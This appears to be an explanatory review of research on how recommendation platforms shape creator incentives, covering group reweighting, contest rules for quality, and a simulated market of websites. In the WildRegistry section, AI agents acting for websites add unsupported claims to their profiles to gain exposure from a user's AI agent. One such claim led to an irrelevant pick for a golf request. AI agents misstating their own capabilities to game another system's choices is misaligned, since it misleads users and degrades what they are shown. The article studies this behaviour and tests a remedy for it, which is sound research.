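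In one simulation, a user with average tastes was at the centre of a map, surrounded by four users with different tastes. There were five creators, enough to give each user a perfect match, but two stayed at the centre, two served one outer user each, and the fifth settled between the other two outer users. No small change would have increased the reward for the creators near the centre. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, two creators moved outwards towards the neglected users.

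The proposed algorithm finds such adjustments automatically. It divides users into groups, each starting with a weight of 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Measure the average benefit $\bar u_g$ that each group $g$ receives over a set period.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{-\alpha\bar u_g}$, where $\alpha$ controls the size of the adjustment.
3. Rescale the weights so that they average 1, and keep each within fixed limits, such as 0.2 and 5.
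4. Apply the new weights and wait for creators to respond.

Suppose two groups get average benefits of 0.8 and 0.4, and $\alpha=0.5$. After one update, their weights are 0.90 and 1.10. If the benefits stay the same for ten updates, the weights become 0.24 and 1.76. The gap keeps growing as long as one group is less satisfied, even if that group is just harder to please, so the limits in the third step matter. Yao and colleagues' proof that a small update raises welfare covers only a simplified case with many creators and user groups that have nothing in common.

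The platform can use the weights to pay more for serving neglected groups. If it cannot change payments, it can choose these groups' recommendations more randomly or from a longer list of candidates. Both alternatives let more creators discover the groups, but group members may see less suitable content at first.

Longer candidate lists, higher payments and more random choices all raised welfare in simulations with 200 creators and 2,000 artificial users. Longer candidate lists worked best and improved the average result for every group. Higher payments helped small groups but somewhat hurt large ones. More random choices raised total welfare but widened the differences between groups. The results were similar in a simulation based on film ratings.

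Yao and colleagues then tested longer candidate lists for three weeks on a large, unnamed short-video platform. The test and comparison groups each contained 3% of the platform's users and 3% of its creators. Users saw only videos by creators in their own group, so the researchers could measure effects on both users and creators. The method applied to recent videos that few people had seen. Normally, a user could receive only the 1% of these videos that best matched their tastes, but the test relaxed this limit for groups with high weights.

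Likes per view rose by 1.13%, views of new videos by 0.76% and the number of topics each user watched by 0.71%. These relative increases were all statistically significant. Likes rose by 0.43% in the five largest user groups and by 1.36% in the smallest groups, which together accounted for about a quarter of views.

A live test is stronger evidence than a simulation, but this one does not show that creators changed what they made, because the platform also changed which videos users received, and this alone could have raised likes. The share of popular creators who were active each day was 0.2% lower than in the comparison group in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third. Yao and colleagues suggest that creators needed more time to respond. The test also based its weights on recent changes in each group's like rate, whereas the simulations used the level of satisfaction.

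This method needs the least information of those meant to improve what creators make. The operator has to measure satisfaction by group, but does not need to know creators' abilities or costs, or how much attention each position gets.

### When the best item should not take everything

Spreading exposure can also affect how much creators invest in quality. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026), $n$ creators each choose a quality $q$ and pay $q^{\beta}$ to produce it. All users have the same taste. The platform shows the item ranked $k$th with probability $p_k$, and each display earns its creator 1.

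With $\beta$ above 1, each improvement in quality costs more than the last. Always showing the best item then produces a lower average quality across all content than choosing at random among all but the worst. It still gives users better content. These figures for $\beta=2$ follow from the equilibrium formulas of Golrezaei and colleagues:

| Creators | Rule | Average quality of all content | Average quality users see |
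|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | Always show the best | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| | Random, except the worst | 0.555 | 0.625 |
| **100** | Always show the best | 0.020 | 0.669 |
| | Random, except the worst | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Creators spend their entire expected revenue on quality under both rules, so with three creators each spends a third on average. If only the best item is shown, some creators spend close to 1 and others almost nothing, whereas nobody spends more than a half if the best two items are equally likely to be shown. Quality is the square root of spending in this example, so average quality is higher when creators spend the same total more evenly. Users do not benefit, however, because they see the second-best item half the time.

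If $\beta$ is below 1, always showing the best item is the best rule by both measures. At $\beta=1$, every rule that never shows the worst item produces the same average quality. Choosing at random among all items would be a mistake at any $\beta$, because creators would get the same exposure regardless of quality and so would not invest in their content.

An operator may care about both measures, since a catalogue full of poor content could damage its reputation. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that the best rule for any weighted mix of the two measures never shows the worst item, gives all the middle ranks the same chance of being shown, and gives the top item at least as high a chance. With three creators and $\beta=2$, always showing the best item beats choosing at random between the top two if the quality users see gets more than about 31% of the weight.

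If the goal is only user welfare, the operator just has to rank items correctly. To find the best compromise between user welfare and average quality, it also needs to know how steeply creators' costs rise. The model doesn't cover variety, because everyone in it agrees on which item is better.

### Rewarding websites for what they deliver

All these rules assume that the operator can judge content well. In WildRegistry, a market of 100 websites simulated by Guo and colleagues, the user's agent can judge websites only by their own profiles, so the operator instead learns from what each website has delivered before.

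The requests come from six months of real traffic to a search service, and the websites hold 18.4 million documents in total. The main test covers 4,675 requests on 60 active days. Ten websites have agents that can rewrite their profiles after each day, while the other 90 profiles never change. Each agent sees only a record of which requests it received and whether the final answer cited its documents. It can keep its profile, add claims that this record supports, or add unsupported claims.

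Guo and colleagues score selection quality from 0 to 100 by comparing the user agent's five highest-ranked websites with the best possible ranking. They measure exposure as the percentage of citations that go to the ten adaptive websites, giving more weight to citations near the top of an answer.

| | Selection quality | Exposure of the ten adaptive websites | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All profiles fixed** | 51.91 | 5.11 | 0 |
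| **Ten websites rewrite profiles** | 50.66 | 7.60 | 0 |
| **Rewriting, with penalties only** | 50.87 | 7.14 | −0.02 |
| **Rewriting, with rewards only** | 52.06 | 6.36 | +0.78 |
| **Rewriting, with both** | 52.80 | 7.34 | +2.01 |

Rewriting raised the adaptive websites' exposure by almost half and made the user agent's choices worse. Most of the harm occurred on requests where none of the ten had anything relevant. For example, Academia.edu added a line recommending itself for research and sustainability, and the agent then chose it for a request about golf tourism in Spain.

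The competition settled. Agents changed the terms in their profiles 39% of the time in the first third of the test, but only 2.5% of the time in the last 20 days. Guo and colleagues call this an approximate rewriting equilibrium. The drop shows that agents using one rewriting method had almost stopped making changes, but a website might still have gained from a different method.

Their remedy, *delivery credit*, combines a reward with a penalty. Before the user agent chooses websites for a request, the platform looks for similar past requests. If an answer to one of them cited a website's documents and those documents fit the new request, the platform adds this evidence to the website's profile. After the agent's first choice, the platform penalizes websites that have revised their profiles by removing any that the agent has chosen for at least two comparable requests but never cited. It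 can fill one vacant place with a website that has a record of citations. In the golf example, the Guardian replaced Academia.edu.

With both parts in place, selection quality was 2.14 points higher than with rewriting alone, and 0.89 points higher (95% interval 0.18 to 1.60) than when no website rewrote its profile. The adaptive websites kept about 90% of the exposure they had gained by rewriting.

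The rule also changed the websites' content. By the end, the share of claims without a record of delivery was 44% lower than under rewriting alone. Guo and colleagues then gave the user agent only the profiles, with no evidence attached and no penalties. Over the last 40 days, its choices were 2.47 points better with the profiles written under delivery credit. Honest claims had led to more citations, which gave the websites' agents more reason to keep them.

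Keeping separate records for each kind of request mattered because a website can be excellent on medicine and poor on golf, which a single score would not show. In a 30-day test, ranking websites by one overall reputation score lowered selection quality from 51.01 to 41.95, while delivery credit raised it to 53.27.

### What the welfare gain of 2.01 counts

To combine the two measures, Guo and colleagues work out how much selection quality the market lost for each point of exposure that the adaptive websites gained by rewriting:

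$$\lambda=\frac{51.91-50.66}{7.60-5.11}=\frac{1.25}{2.49}=0.502.$$

They then compare delivery credit with rewriting alone, valuing each point of exposure at 0.502 points of quality:

$$(52.80-50.66)+0.502\,(7.34-7.60)=2.14-0.13=2.01.$$

This calculation leaves out the exposure of the other 90 websites. An answer has limited room for citations, so nearly all the exposure the ten adaptive websites gained came from the other 90. If every website's exposure counted equally, total exposure would hardly change, and the gain over rewriting alone would be about 2.14. Guo and colleagues count only the ten because no other websites make choices in the game, but that doesn't justify ignoring the others' losses.

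The exchange rate also cannot show which of two markets is better for users, although it can rank rules within one market. Both the market with fixed profiles and the market with rewriting score zero, even though users were worse off with rewriting. If rewriting had done twice as much harm, each point of exposure would have counted for twice as much.

The effect on answers, which are what users care about, was smaller. The quality of the cited documents was 41.32 with fixed profiles, 40.85 with rewriting and 41.56 with delivery credit. In a separate test of written answers, ratings for correctness, completeness and support from sources were all about 4.55 under rewriting, and delivery credit raised each by less than 0.02.

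Delivery credit also improved selection in further simulations. In two more 60-day runs, welfare rose by 1.31 and 1.58. In a 30-day run with a Qwen model, rewriting did not harm selection quality, but delivery credit still raised it by 2.00 points. When websites could rewrite their documents as well as their profiles, delivery credit improved selection by about one point but cut the adaptive websites' exposure from 6.94 to 5.42.

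The operator needs a record of selections and citations across the whole market, but it does not need to know any website's true quality or costs. Only 28% of the requests resembled an earlier request for which some website had delivered. The record also shows only that the answering model cited a document, not that the document was right or helped anyone. The same 100 websites took part throughout, so the test cannot show whether a new website would struggle to get started without a record.

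### Operators with aims of their own

An operator that earns money from each display has little reason to adopt the Shapley mediator. In the three-user game, the mediator shows 2.6 items on average, compared with 3 under a rule that always shows something. The mediator leaves the screen empty most often when every item is poor, which is when leaving it empty would help users most.

Paying for contribution can be expensive. In the football and chess example, the two creators add 4 to user welfare, so full payment would give them everything users gain. If production cost nothing, the operator could pay a tenth of each contribution without changing anyone's choice. When production is costly, lower payments can lead creators to drop content that is worth more to users than it costs to make. An operator usually earns less than the full value its users receive, so it may be unable to pay enough.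 Yao and colleagues leave open the question of a limited budget.

The scheme maximises whatever measure of welfare the operator chooses, so it can also serve aims that conflict with users' interests. If an operator sometimes moves a sponsored item from sixth place to second, it can adjust the attention weights to match. Creators will then adapt to a page with advertising on it, and the scheme gives the operator no reason to show fewer advertisements. The short-video platform in the live test measured satisfaction by likes, but an operator that chose viewing time could use the same algorithm to direct creators towards whichever groups watched too little.

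Compared with rewriting alone, delivery credit on WildRegistry raises selection quality by 2.14 points and lowers the adaptive websites' exposure by 0.26 points. An operator that weighs these two measures against each other will prefer delivery credit if quality gets more than $0.26/(0.26+2.14)$, or about 11%, of the weight. Across the four settings that Guo and colleagues tested, the highest threshold for preferring delivery credit to every alternative was 33%. A marketplace that earns most of its income from the websites it lists, for example by selling them better placement, could easily give quality less weight than these thresholds require and leave the exaggerated profiles uncorrected.
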